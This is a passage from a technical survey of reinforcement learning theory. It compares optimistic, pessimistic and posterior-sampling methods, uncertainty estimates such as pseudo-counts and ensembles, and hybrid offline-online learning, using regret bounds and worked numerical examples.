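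Finding the best policy exactly would require evaluating every policy, which is impractical, so Xie and colleagues propose PSPI, which alternates between a pessimistic evaluation and a small change to the policy. Its error bound falls only as $n^{-1/5}$ in general and as $n^{-1/3}$ for linear functions, so halving the bound takes 32 or 8 times as much data, compared with 4 times at a rate of $n^{-1/2}$. Jiang and Xie add that the practical implementation loses this guarantee because it fits values with ordinary one-step updates. These updates determine the values of later steps first, so pessimism at the starting state can hardly influence them.

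### Pseudo-counts in deep reinforcement learning

A neural network learns its own features, and its predictions aren't linear in its parameters. A common shortcut is to treat the network's last layer as $\phi$ and compute the linear width from it. Jiang and Xie note that this also loses the guarantee.

Pseudo-counts, which Bellemare and colleagues introduced in 2016, estimate how often the learner has seen something similar. They use a model that assigns a probability to each observation. If the probability of an observation is $\rho$ before the model trains on it once more and $\rho'$ afterwards, the pseudo-count is

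$$\hat N = \frac{\rho(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

This formula returns the true count when the model's probabilities are the observed frequencies. If the model's probability for an observation rises from 0.001 to 0.0011 after it trains on that observation once more, the pseudo-count is about 10. Training on one observation also raises the probability of similar ones, so they share counts, but observations the model treats as similar may have different values.

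*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) describes another method, which it credits to Lobel and colleagues (2023). The method attaches a random label of $+1$ or $-1$ to each visit and trains a network to predict the labels. The best prediction after $N$ visits is the average of $N$ random signs, and its expected square is $1/N$. The square of one prediction is too noisy to use, so the method averages the squares over several sets of labels. With 20 sets, the estimate of $1/N$ is typically off by about a third. In linear regression, the same procedure gives approximately $\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi$, which is the squared confidence width for a linear MDP without the factor $\beta$.

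### How well does ensemble disagreement measure uncertainty?

The linear width also has a Bayesian interpretation. Jin and colleagues show that with a normal prior on the coefficients and noise of variance 1, the posterior standard deviation of a prediction is $\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}$. Predictions from models drawn from the posterior would therefore have this standard deviation. Deep ensembles imitate this by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points and using the spread of their predictions as the width.

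According to *UNIQ* (2026), the 2020 offline method MOPO subtracts from the reward a multiple of the disagreement among transition models. *UNIQ* cites evidence that this disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, as a penalty requires. But its scale differs from task to task, so *UNIQ* uses conformal calibration to set the scale from observed errors. The general weakness of such calibration is that the errors come from actions in the dataset, while the penalty matters most for actions outside it.

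A count-based width measures how much an estimate would change with a different sample of data. The spread of an ensemble whose members differ only in training randomness measures how much the estimate changes between training runs on the same data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates these two sources of variation by also training on resampled datasets. Training randomness contributed more than data sampling across several deep learning tasks, none of them in reinforcement learning. Such an ensemble may therefore capture much of the variation in a network's predictions but miss the part that a visit count measures.

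*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) is more critical of ensemble disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. If the training objective has a single solution, all networks converge to it and their disagreement falls below the true uncertainty. If many solutions fit the data perfectly, the disagreement comes from the networks' random initial weights. In a linear model of this second case, the ensemble's variance is the correct variance multiplied by $(\alpha/\tau)^2$, where $\alpha$ is the scale of the initial weights and $\tau$ the scale of the prior. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\tau = 1$, the ensemble understates the variance a hundredfold, and with $\alpha = 3$ it overstates it ninefold. The networks still disagree in the directions that the data don't cover, so their disagreement can rank unfamiliar inputs correctly even when its size is arbitrary. This fits the finding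 that the scale needs calibration for each task.

Calibrating the scale of the networks' disagreement doesn't help with actions tried only once. Networks that fit their data perfectly all reproduce the single recorded outcome, so they agree with each other, whereas a count-based width would be close to its maximum. Such actions mislead an offline learner most easily. In practice, training often stops before the fit is perfect, so some disagreement remains, but its size depends on when training stops.

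Disagreement also can't reveal that the environment has changed. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) tests this with models that predict how a block moves when a simulated pusher touches it. The ensemble receives only the first frame and the planned actions, so a change halfway through doesn't affect its predictions or their disagreement. A visit count has the same limitation, because using it assumes that the next transition follows the same probabilities as the recorded ones.

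## When is optimism or pessimism the wrong choice?

A pessimistic learner trained on fixed data is guaranteed a small loss if the data cover the optimal policy well. If they don't, the guarantee is of little use, and a learner that prefers rarely tried actions may do better. Optimism, which puts an upper bound on every value, is enough for efficient exploration, but some methods explore just as efficiently without such bounds. Many learners have both a fixed dataset and a chance to act, so they need a rule for switching between optimism and pessimism.

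### Optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules on the same data

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, study the simplest offline problem, with one state and $k$ actions. The dataset contains $n_i$ tries of action $i$, and the learner picks the action with the highest index,

$$\text{average payoff of } i + \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

A positive $\alpha$ makes the rule optimistic and a negative $\alpha$ makes it pessimistic. With $\alpha = 0$, the rule compares plain averages. The value of $\alpha$ can be anywhere between $-\beta$ and $\beta$, where $\beta = \sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ gives the usual confidence interval.

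All of these rules have nearly the same worst-case loss, at most $12\sqrt{\ln(k/\delta)/n_{\min}}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the count of the least-tried action. No method can guarantee a loss below the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$. The sign of $\alpha$ doesn't affect this bound. Let $w$ be the width for the least-tried action, which is the largest width. If every interval is valid, each average is within $w$ of the true mean, and the adjustment moves the index by at most another $w$ in either direction. Each index is therefore within $2w$ of the true mean, so the action with the highest index is at most $4w$ worse than the best one.

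The rules perform very differently on individual problems. Xiao and colleagues show that the pessimistic rule does well if the data contain many tries of at least one good action. The optimistic rule does well if, for some good action, the data contain many tries of every worse action.

Suppose five actions have a mean payoff of 0.8, five others have a mean of 0.2, and the noise has standard deviation 1. The data contain 1,000 tries of each of five of the ten actions and one try of each of the rest. If the five well-tried actions are the good ones, the pessimist picks one of them, while the optimist picks a bad action and loses 0.6. If the well-tried actions are the bad ones, the pessimist loses 0.6 and the optimist loses nothing. But only one of the 252 ways to choose the five well-tried actions leaves out every good action. Averaged over all 252, the pessimist loses about 0.002, while the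 optimist picks the rarely tried action with the highest single payoff and loses roughly 0.2.

Xiao and colleagues prove a general version of this count for their upper bounds. If the set of $m$ well-tried actions is equally likely to be any set of that size, the pessimist has the smaller bound with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{m!\,(k-m)!}{k!}.$$

That is one half for two actions and 99.6% for the ten above. In their simulations, the share of problems in which pessimism had the smallest actual loss also approached 1 as the number of actions grew. They also built problems with 100 actions in which optimism did best, by giving the best action or the ten best actions very few tries. A real dataset is rarely a random selection of actions, though. Someone trying to do well probably tried good actions more often, which favours pessimism further. The opposite may hold if the data come from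 testing suspected failures.

Xiao and colleagues also prove that no offline rule is nearly as good as the best one on every problem, even with only two actions, although such rules exist for interactive bandits. For any offline rule with a near-optimal worst case, there is a problem on which another such rule has a smaller loss, by a factor that grows without limit as the amount of data increases.

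This impossibility result matters less in practice than it may seem to, because its proof uses very easy problems. With 100 tries of each of two actions, the proof compares problems in which the actions' means differ by 1. A learner that compares averages picks the wrong action about once in a trillion datasets. A learner that favours the first action by 0.1 makes about 200 times fewer mistakes when the first action is better and about 130 times more mistakes when the second is better. These ratios are large, but the mistakes are too rare in either case to affect the choice of method. The ten-action example is better evidence that the right rule depends on the problem, because the losses themselves are large.

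### Why counting coverage favours pessimism

To separate the rules, Xiao and colleagues then divide each rule's loss by the difficulty of the problem. They measure difficulty by the error a good statistician would make in estimating the best action's payoff after learning which action is best. The pessimistic rule's ratio is at most of order $\sqrt{\log n}$ for $n$ tries in total, while the ratios of the optimistic rule and of comparing averages have no such limit. If the best action has 1,000 tries, its payoff is easy to estimate and a large loss gives a large ratio, but if it has a single try, almost any loss gives a small ratio.

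Limiting the coverage coefficient $C^*$ has a similar effect. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 tries of action A and two of action B. $C^*$ is about 1 if A is the better action and 501 if B is. Xiao and colleagues' first analysis takes the worst case over both possibilities. A guarantee for problems with $C^* \le 2$ covers only the case where A is better. In that case the pessimist loses at most about $\sqrt{2/1{,}002} \approx 0.04$, ignoring constants and logarithms, while the optimist picks B and can lose nearly 1.

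*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* proves that for $C^* \ge 2$ no rule improves on the pessimistic rule's bound of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$ by more than a logarithmic factor, where $N$ is the total number of tries. Comparing averages can lose nearly 0.3 with $C^*$ as low as 1.1, however large the dataset. Sentenac and colleagues point out that this doesn't contradict the result that all three rules are minimax optimal. The minimax analysis fixes the visit counts and lets any action be the best, while the $C^*$ analysis fixes how well the data cover the best action.

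The case for pessimism therefore rests on mathematics and on a belief that the data cover the best action. If the best action might be one the data neglect, a coverage-based bound gives no useful guarantee of near-optimal performance. A pessimistic algorithm is still guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover.

### When copying the data beats pessimism

With one state and $C^* < 2$, copying the most frequent action beats pessimism because its failure probability falls exponentially with the number of tries. But copying fails when a worse action is more common in the data than the best one. If the best action makes up 40% of the data and a worse action makes up 60%, copying becomes more likely to pick the worse action as the number of tries grows.

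*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* shows that no single setting of the penalty is best in both cases. Let the penalty be $L/\sqrt{N(a)}$, where $N(a)$ is how many times action $a$ was tried. A very large $L$ outweighs the average payoffs and makes the pessimist choose the most frequent action, while $L = 0$ makes it compare averages. At $C^* = 1.5$, the loss can be of order $e^{-32L}$ times a power of $1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of tries, so it falls exponentially with a power of $N$ only if $L$ grows as a power of $N$. At $C^* = 6$, the loss can be as large as $\sqrt{L/N}$. With 10,000 tries and $L = \sqrt N = 100$, that is 0.1, ten times the value at $L = 1$.

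The advantage of copying disappears once there are at least two states. A state that comes up with probability $1/N$ is missing from about 37% of datasets of size $N$, and the learner then has to guess what to do in that state. Its expected loss is therefore at least of order $1/N$, so no method can keep an exponential rate.

Copying can also go wrong in a rare state even when the data as a whole look nearly expert. Suppose $C^* = 1.25$, so that up to a fifth of the data may consist of bad decisions. These could all be the same bad action in one state that the best policy visits 10% of the time. That state's best action then makes up 8% of the data and the bad action 20%, so a learner that copies the majority chooses the bad action there no matter how much data it has. With 10,000 tries, a pessimistic learner has 800 tries of the good action and 2,000 of the bad one, and it can usually tell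 them apart.

For one-step decisions with $S \ge 2$ states, the paper proves that the pessimistic rule's loss is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

and that no method does better, up to logarithms. The rule doesn't need to know $C^*$. With purely expert data the first term vanishes and the rule matches imitation. In 2021 the paper conjectured that pessimistic value iteration adapts in the same way in MDPs. Its own upper bound there had $C^*$ where the lower bound has $C^* - 1$, except for data within $1/N$ of expert quality.

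### Exploring with values that may be too low

The proof for optimistic learners removes one of two error terms because the learner's estimate is an upper bound on the optimal value. If the estimate is sometimes slightly too low, that term is small instead of zero, and MORE-UCBVI uses this to remove a logarithm.

Zamir and colleagues cite a method that gives up strict optimism for a simpler bonus, EQO, from Lee and Oh's *Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Optimism* (2025). Its bonus is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the visit count, and it doesn't estimate any variance. The following calculation shows why such a bonus can be enough. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the variance term of Bernstein's inequality satisfies

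$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2L}{N}} \le \frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{H} + \frac{HL}{2\lambda N},$$

where $L$ is the logarithm. A bonus of order $HL/(\lambda N)$ covers the last term and the range term but leaves $\lambda\sigma^2/H$ uncovered, so the estimate may be too low by that amount at each step. The shortfalls add up along the optimal policy's path. By the law of total variance, the variances there sum to at most $H^2/4$, so the total shortfall is at most $\lambda H/4$ per episode. The bonuses add regret of order $H^2SA/\lambda$ over all episodes, because the sum of $1/N$ grows only logarithmically.

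A small $\lambda$ means small shortfalls but large bonuses. With $\lambda = \sqrt{HSA/K}$, the shortfalls and bonuses each contribute regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, the minimax rate. In the running example ($H = 10$, $S = 20$, $A = 5$, $K = 100{,}000$), $\lambda$ is 0.1, the shortfall is at most 0.25 per episode, and the bonuses contribute about 1 per episode before constants and logarithms. The learner never computes a variance, but the proof still uses Bernstein's inequality and the law of total variance.

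### Optimism without a bonus

The quantile-of-means method, published by Cassel and Rosenberg in June 2026, replaces the bonus with a low quantile of estimates from separate groups of observations. Its values are still optimistic with high probability if enough groups underestimate the loss.

Plain averages aren't guaranteed to underestimate the loss often enough. Suppose a loss is 10 with probability 99% and 0 otherwise, so the mean is 9.9. An average based on one observation is below the mean only 1% of the time. Cassel and Rosenberg therefore divide each group's sum by the group size plus one, so a single observation of 10 gives an estimate of 5, which is below 9.9. An inequality that Feige proved in 2004 implies that, for any nonnegative losses, this estimate is below the mean with probability at least 1/13. With 641 groups, on average at least about 49 should underestimate the loss,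 and the method needs only ten.

This inequality uses only the mean, so the algorithm is the same for bounded and heavy-tailed losses. By contrast, computing the width for a bonus requires knowing which inequality applies to the data.

The method's optimism comes largely from groups that are empty at the start, each of which gives an estimate of 0, the smallest possible loss. With 641 groups, at least ten are empty until the action's 632nd visit, so the tenth-lowest estimate is 0 until then. In the running example, a learner that divided its visits evenly would try each action about 1,000 times in a given state and step, and for nearly two thirds of those tries it would have no reason to prefer any action.

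The regret bound is

$$22\,\kappa\sqrt{\min\{\mathbb Q^*, HV^*\}\,HSAK} + 1{,}924\,\kappa^3H^3S^2A,$$

where $\kappa$ is a logarithm, $\mathbb Q^*$ adds up the largest variance at each step, and $V^*$ is the expected loss of the optimal policy. The dependence on $V^*$ helps in problems where the best policy makes few mistakes. If it loses only 0.1 per episode, $HV^*$ is 1 instead of the worst-case 100, and the leading term is ten times smaller. With the constants, however, the leading term exceeds the other one in the running example only after about $4\times10^{18}$ episodes in the worst case.

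The proof uses Freedman's inequality to limit how far the chosen quantile can fall below the true loss. Like proofs for bonus-based algorithms, it sums inverse visit counts and applies the law of total variance. The algorithm is "count-free" in that the learner computes no count-based width, but it must still keep the groups equal in size. Cassel and Rosenberg leave open whether the method extends to linear models or neural networks.

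### Posterior sampling

Posterior sampling begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible environments. Before each episode, the learner updates this distribution with its data, draws one environment from the resulting posterior, and follows the optimal policy for that environment. The method needs no bonus, and its value estimate is often too low.

Suppose action A always gives a reward of 0.5, and the learner believes there is a 30% chance that action B always gives 1 and a 70% chance that it always gives 0. If the learner draws an environment from these beliefs each episode and acts optimally for it, it tries B in 30% of episodes. With probability 21%, B is good but the learner draws the environment in which B is bad, so it expects a value of 0.5 when the optimal value is 1.

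Posterior sampling's underestimates of the optimal value cancel out on average. Given the data so far, the true and sampled environments have the same distribution, so their optimal values have the same mean, 0.65 in this example. The expected loss is therefore the average amount by which the learner overestimates the value of its own policy. Optimism removes the underestimation error in every episode, while posterior sampling removes it only on average.

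Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, prove that the method has Bayesian regret, meaning regret averaged over the prior, of order

$$\sqrt{H^3SAK} + S^2AH^2$$

up to logarithms, for any prior. Earlier results needed priors in which different parts of the environment are independent, or had larger rates, and the minimax rate was an open conjecture. The difficulty is that the sampled transition probabilities and the sampled values belong to the same random environment, so Bernstein's inequality doesn't apply to their combination directly. Goo and Hong insert the empirical model $\hat P$ between the sampled model $P^k$ and the true one $P$, and write $V^k$ for the optimal values in the sampled environment:

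$$(P^k - P)V^k = (P^k - \hat P)V^k + (\hat P - P)V^* + (\hat P - P)(V^k - V^*).$$

1. The term $(\hat P - P)V^*$ is the familiar error for a fixed function, and the empirical Bernstein inequality bounds it.
2. The term $(P^k - \hat P)V^k$ is the same error in an imagined world where the sampled environment is the true one. Since both environments have the same distribution given the data, the inequality fails equally rarely for both.
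3. The last term resembles the correction term in UCBVI's proof. Its second factor depends on the data, so the bound has an extra factor of $\sqrt S$.

They keep this factor out of the leading rate by applying a version of the law of total variance to the difference $V^k - V^*$. The variances of this difference along an episode add up to at most $2H$ times the sum of the estimation errors and the regret in that episode, so they shrink as the learner improves. Bounding the two value functions separately would leave a variance of order $H^2$ in every episode and keep the factor $\sqrt S$ in the leading rate. In the running example, the leading term exceeds the other term after about 400,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

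A bound on regret averaged over the prior is a weaker guarantee than a bound that holds for every environment. Regret is never negative, so the regret in an environment with prior probability $p$ is at most $1/p$ times this bound, or 1,000 times the bound when $p = 0.001$. The theorem also assumes that the learner samples from the exact posterior, which can be hard to compute for a complicated prior.

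| Method | Are the values upper bounds? | How the proof uses Bernstein-type inequalities | How it uses total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCBVI | Yes, with high probability | To set the bonus | To bound the sum of bonuses |
| Bonus proportional to $1/N$ | Only up to a small shortfall | To set the bonus | To bound the shortfall |
| Quantile of means | Yes, with high probability | To limit the excess optimism | To bound the sum of errors |
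| Posterior sampling | No | In the analysis only | To bound errors and the value mismatch |

All four analyses also sum inverse visit counts. These results show that a near-minimax rate doesn't require a bonus, but they don't replace the mathematics of confidence intervals.

### How much time is left?

A learner that starts with a dataset and then acts for $T$ rounds has reasons to use both optimism and pessimism. Sentenac and colleagues compare the two in bandits by measuring the loss against the best action and the loss against the logging policy, which chooses each action as often as it appears in the dataset. The second measure matters to anyone who replaces a working system and doesn't want the replacement to be worse.

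Suppose five actions have 9,000, 900, 90, 9 and 1 recorded tries. The table shows upper bounds on the total loss, ignoring constants and logarithms, with a maximum loss of 1 per round. The optimist's bound also holds against the logging policy, because that policy can't be better than the best action.

| Rounds | Pessimist against the logging policy | Pessimist against the best action | Optimist against the best action |
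|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.4 | 100 | 13 |
| 10,000 | 138 | 10,000 | 191 |
| 1,000,000 | 13,800 | 1,000,000 | 2,200 |

Up to about 20,000 rounds, twice the size of the dataset, the pessimist has the better guarantee against the logging policy. After that, the optimist is better by both measures. The optimist's loss per round keeps shrinking, while the pessimist's bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds because it may never correct its first choice. If the data contain every action equally often, the optimist is at least as good from the start. The right switching time therefore depends on the data as well as on $T$.

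Their algorithm OTO switches by means of an exploration budget. In each round it finds the action with the highest upper bound and the action with the highest lower bound. It plays the optimistic choice if the budget is positive and the pessimistic one otherwise. The budget compares the learner's guaranteed reward with a benchmark slightly below the reward that the pessimistic choice guaranteed at the start. It works with the following quantities:

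1. The allowance per round is $\alpha\beta_0$, where $\alpha$ is a parameter and $\beta_0$ is the pessimist's guaranteed loss per round against the logging policy. In the example, $\beta_0$ is 0.049 at $\delta = 0.01$.
2. With $\alpha = 1$ and 100 rounds to go, the total allowance is about 4.9.
3. Suppose the pessimistic choice guarantees a reward of 0.5, and the optimistic choice guarantees nothing. Each optimistic play then uses up about 0.5, so the learner stops exploring after about nine disappointing tries.
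4. If the tries go well, the lower bound of the new action rises. The algorithm then revalues all earlier tries of that action, which frees up budget for more.

The allowance is larger when the number of rounds $T$ is larger, so the learner explores more at the start. If the learner doesn't know $T$, it starts with a guess of two rounds and doubles the guess whenever that proves too low.

With high probability, OTO loses at most $(1+\alpha)\beta_0$ per round against the logging policy if $T$ is known. Its bound against the best action is the optimist's bound plus a fixed term of $12k\ln(k/\delta)/(\alpha\beta_0)$ for $k$ actions. In the example with $\alpha = 1$, this term is about 7,600 units of reward, so the guarantee against the best action is weak for 10,000 rounds but good for a million. Increasing $\alpha$ shrinks the term but loosens the protection against the logging policy, and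 $\alpha = 0$ gives the pure pessimist. Values between 0.1 and 1 worked best in the researchers' experiments. They expect the idea to extend beyond bandits, but their theorems cover only problems with one state.

### When the old data come from a different environment

OTO assumes that the recorded tries and the new ones come from the same environment. Simulators and old records often violate this assumption. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) allows the transition probabilities to differ, but the learner must know an upper bound $\nu(s,a)$ on the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities for every state and action. The paper also assumes that the rewards are the same and that the transitions don't depend on the step.

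During interaction their learner uses MIN-UCB-VI, which computes two optimistic values for every action. One uses only the new data. The other pools the old and new counts and adds an allowance for the difference between the environments:

$$\text{allowance} = H\,\nu(s,a)\,\frac{N^{\text{old}}}{N^{\text{old}} + N^{\text{new}}}.$$

Both values are upper bounds, so the learner can use the smaller one. Suppose an action has 10,000 old visits and 100 new ones, with $H = 10$ and a next-state standard deviation of 2. Without constants and logarithms, the bonus from the new data alone is 0.30. The pooled bonus is 0.02 plus an allowance of $9.9\nu$, where $\nu$ bounds the difference between the environments. If $\nu = 0.01$, the pooled bonus is 0.12 and the old data help. If $\nu$ is above about 0.028, the learner ignores the old data. Once the learner has 10,000 new visits, this threshold falls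 to 0.0013, because its own data are almost as informative as the pooled data and have no bias.

After the last episode, the learner must output a policy that it can't correct later, so it subtracts the confidence bonus instead of adding it. MAX-LCB-VI computes two pessimistic values from the same two sets of counts and uses the larger one, which is the tighter lower bound.

The regret bound for MIN-UCB-VI is, up to logarithms and constants,

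$$H\min\left\{\sqrt{SAK},\ K\max\{H^2\nu_{\max}, H^3\nu_{\max}^2\} + K\sqrt{\frac{H}{\tau}}\right\},$$

where $\nu_{\max}$ is the largest $\nu(s,a)$. To find $\tau$, imagine that all $KH$ new visits go to the state-action pairs with the fewest old visits and raise the lowest counts to a common level. That level is $\tau$. In the running example with no old data, $\tau$ is 10,000, and the bound is 0.32 per episode. If the old data add 90,000 visits to every pair, $\tau$ is 100,000, and the bound falls to 0.1 if the environments are identical. For the old data to help at all, $\nu_{\max}$ must be below about 0.0002. The corresponding lower bound has one factor of $H$ less in the bias term, so a better method or proof might tolerate a difference ten times larger.

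For the policy that MAX-LCB-VI returns, the bound on the suboptimality is, up to logarithms and constants, the smaller of two quantities. One is $\sqrt{H^2SA/K}$, the rate for new data alone. The other is

$$H^2\nu_{\max} + \sqrt{\frac{H^2S}{n}}, \qquad n = \frac{K_{\text{old}}}{C^*_\nu} + \frac{K}{A},$$

where $K_{\text{old}}$ is the number of old episodes. The coefficient $C^*_\nu$ is the coverage coefficient with the optimal policy's visits in the new environment and the data's visits in the old one. The formula for $n$ shows the exchange rate between the two kinds of data: an old episode is worth $1/C^*_\nu$ and a new one $1/A$. With 100,000 of each and $C^*_\nu = 1.25$, the old data contribute 80,000 and the new data 20,000. The bound is then 0.14 plus $100\nu_{\max}$, compared with 0.32 for new data alone. Old data from random actions, with a coefficient in the millions, would contribute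 almost nothing.

Wu and colleagues tested both algorithms on a small grid with 16 states, four actions and 20 steps. A move in the intended direction succeeded with probability 0.95 in the new environment and with probability 0.75, 0.45 or 0.25 in the old one. MIN-UCB-VI had lower regret than a learner without old data in all these cases. A variant that always used the old data and never switched to the estimate from the new data did worse than learning from scratch when the environments differed a lot. Pessimistic variants without the switch or the allowance got worse quickly as the difference grew, while MAX-LCB-VI stayed stable. Old data from the optimal policy led to better final policies than random data did.

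These results support taking the tighter of two bounds, but they don't test the theorem. Wu and colleagues set the scale of the bonuses to 0.01, whereas the constants in the proof are 2 and 10. The differences between the environments were also hundreds of times larger than those for which the theory guarantees a benefit.

Knowing the limit $\nu$ is the strongest assumption. Wu and colleagues cite a bandit result by Cheung and Lyu that, without some prior knowledge of the difference, no method can guarantee an improvement over using new data alone. Wu and colleagues also propose a version for an unknown difference, which keeps several guesses for each allowance and gradually favours those that lead to higher rewards. When the old data are useless, its regret bound is $H^2SA\sqrt K$, which is $H\sqrt{SA}$ times the bound for learning from scratch. In the running example that factor is 100,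 and the bound falls below the largest possible regret only after a million episodes.
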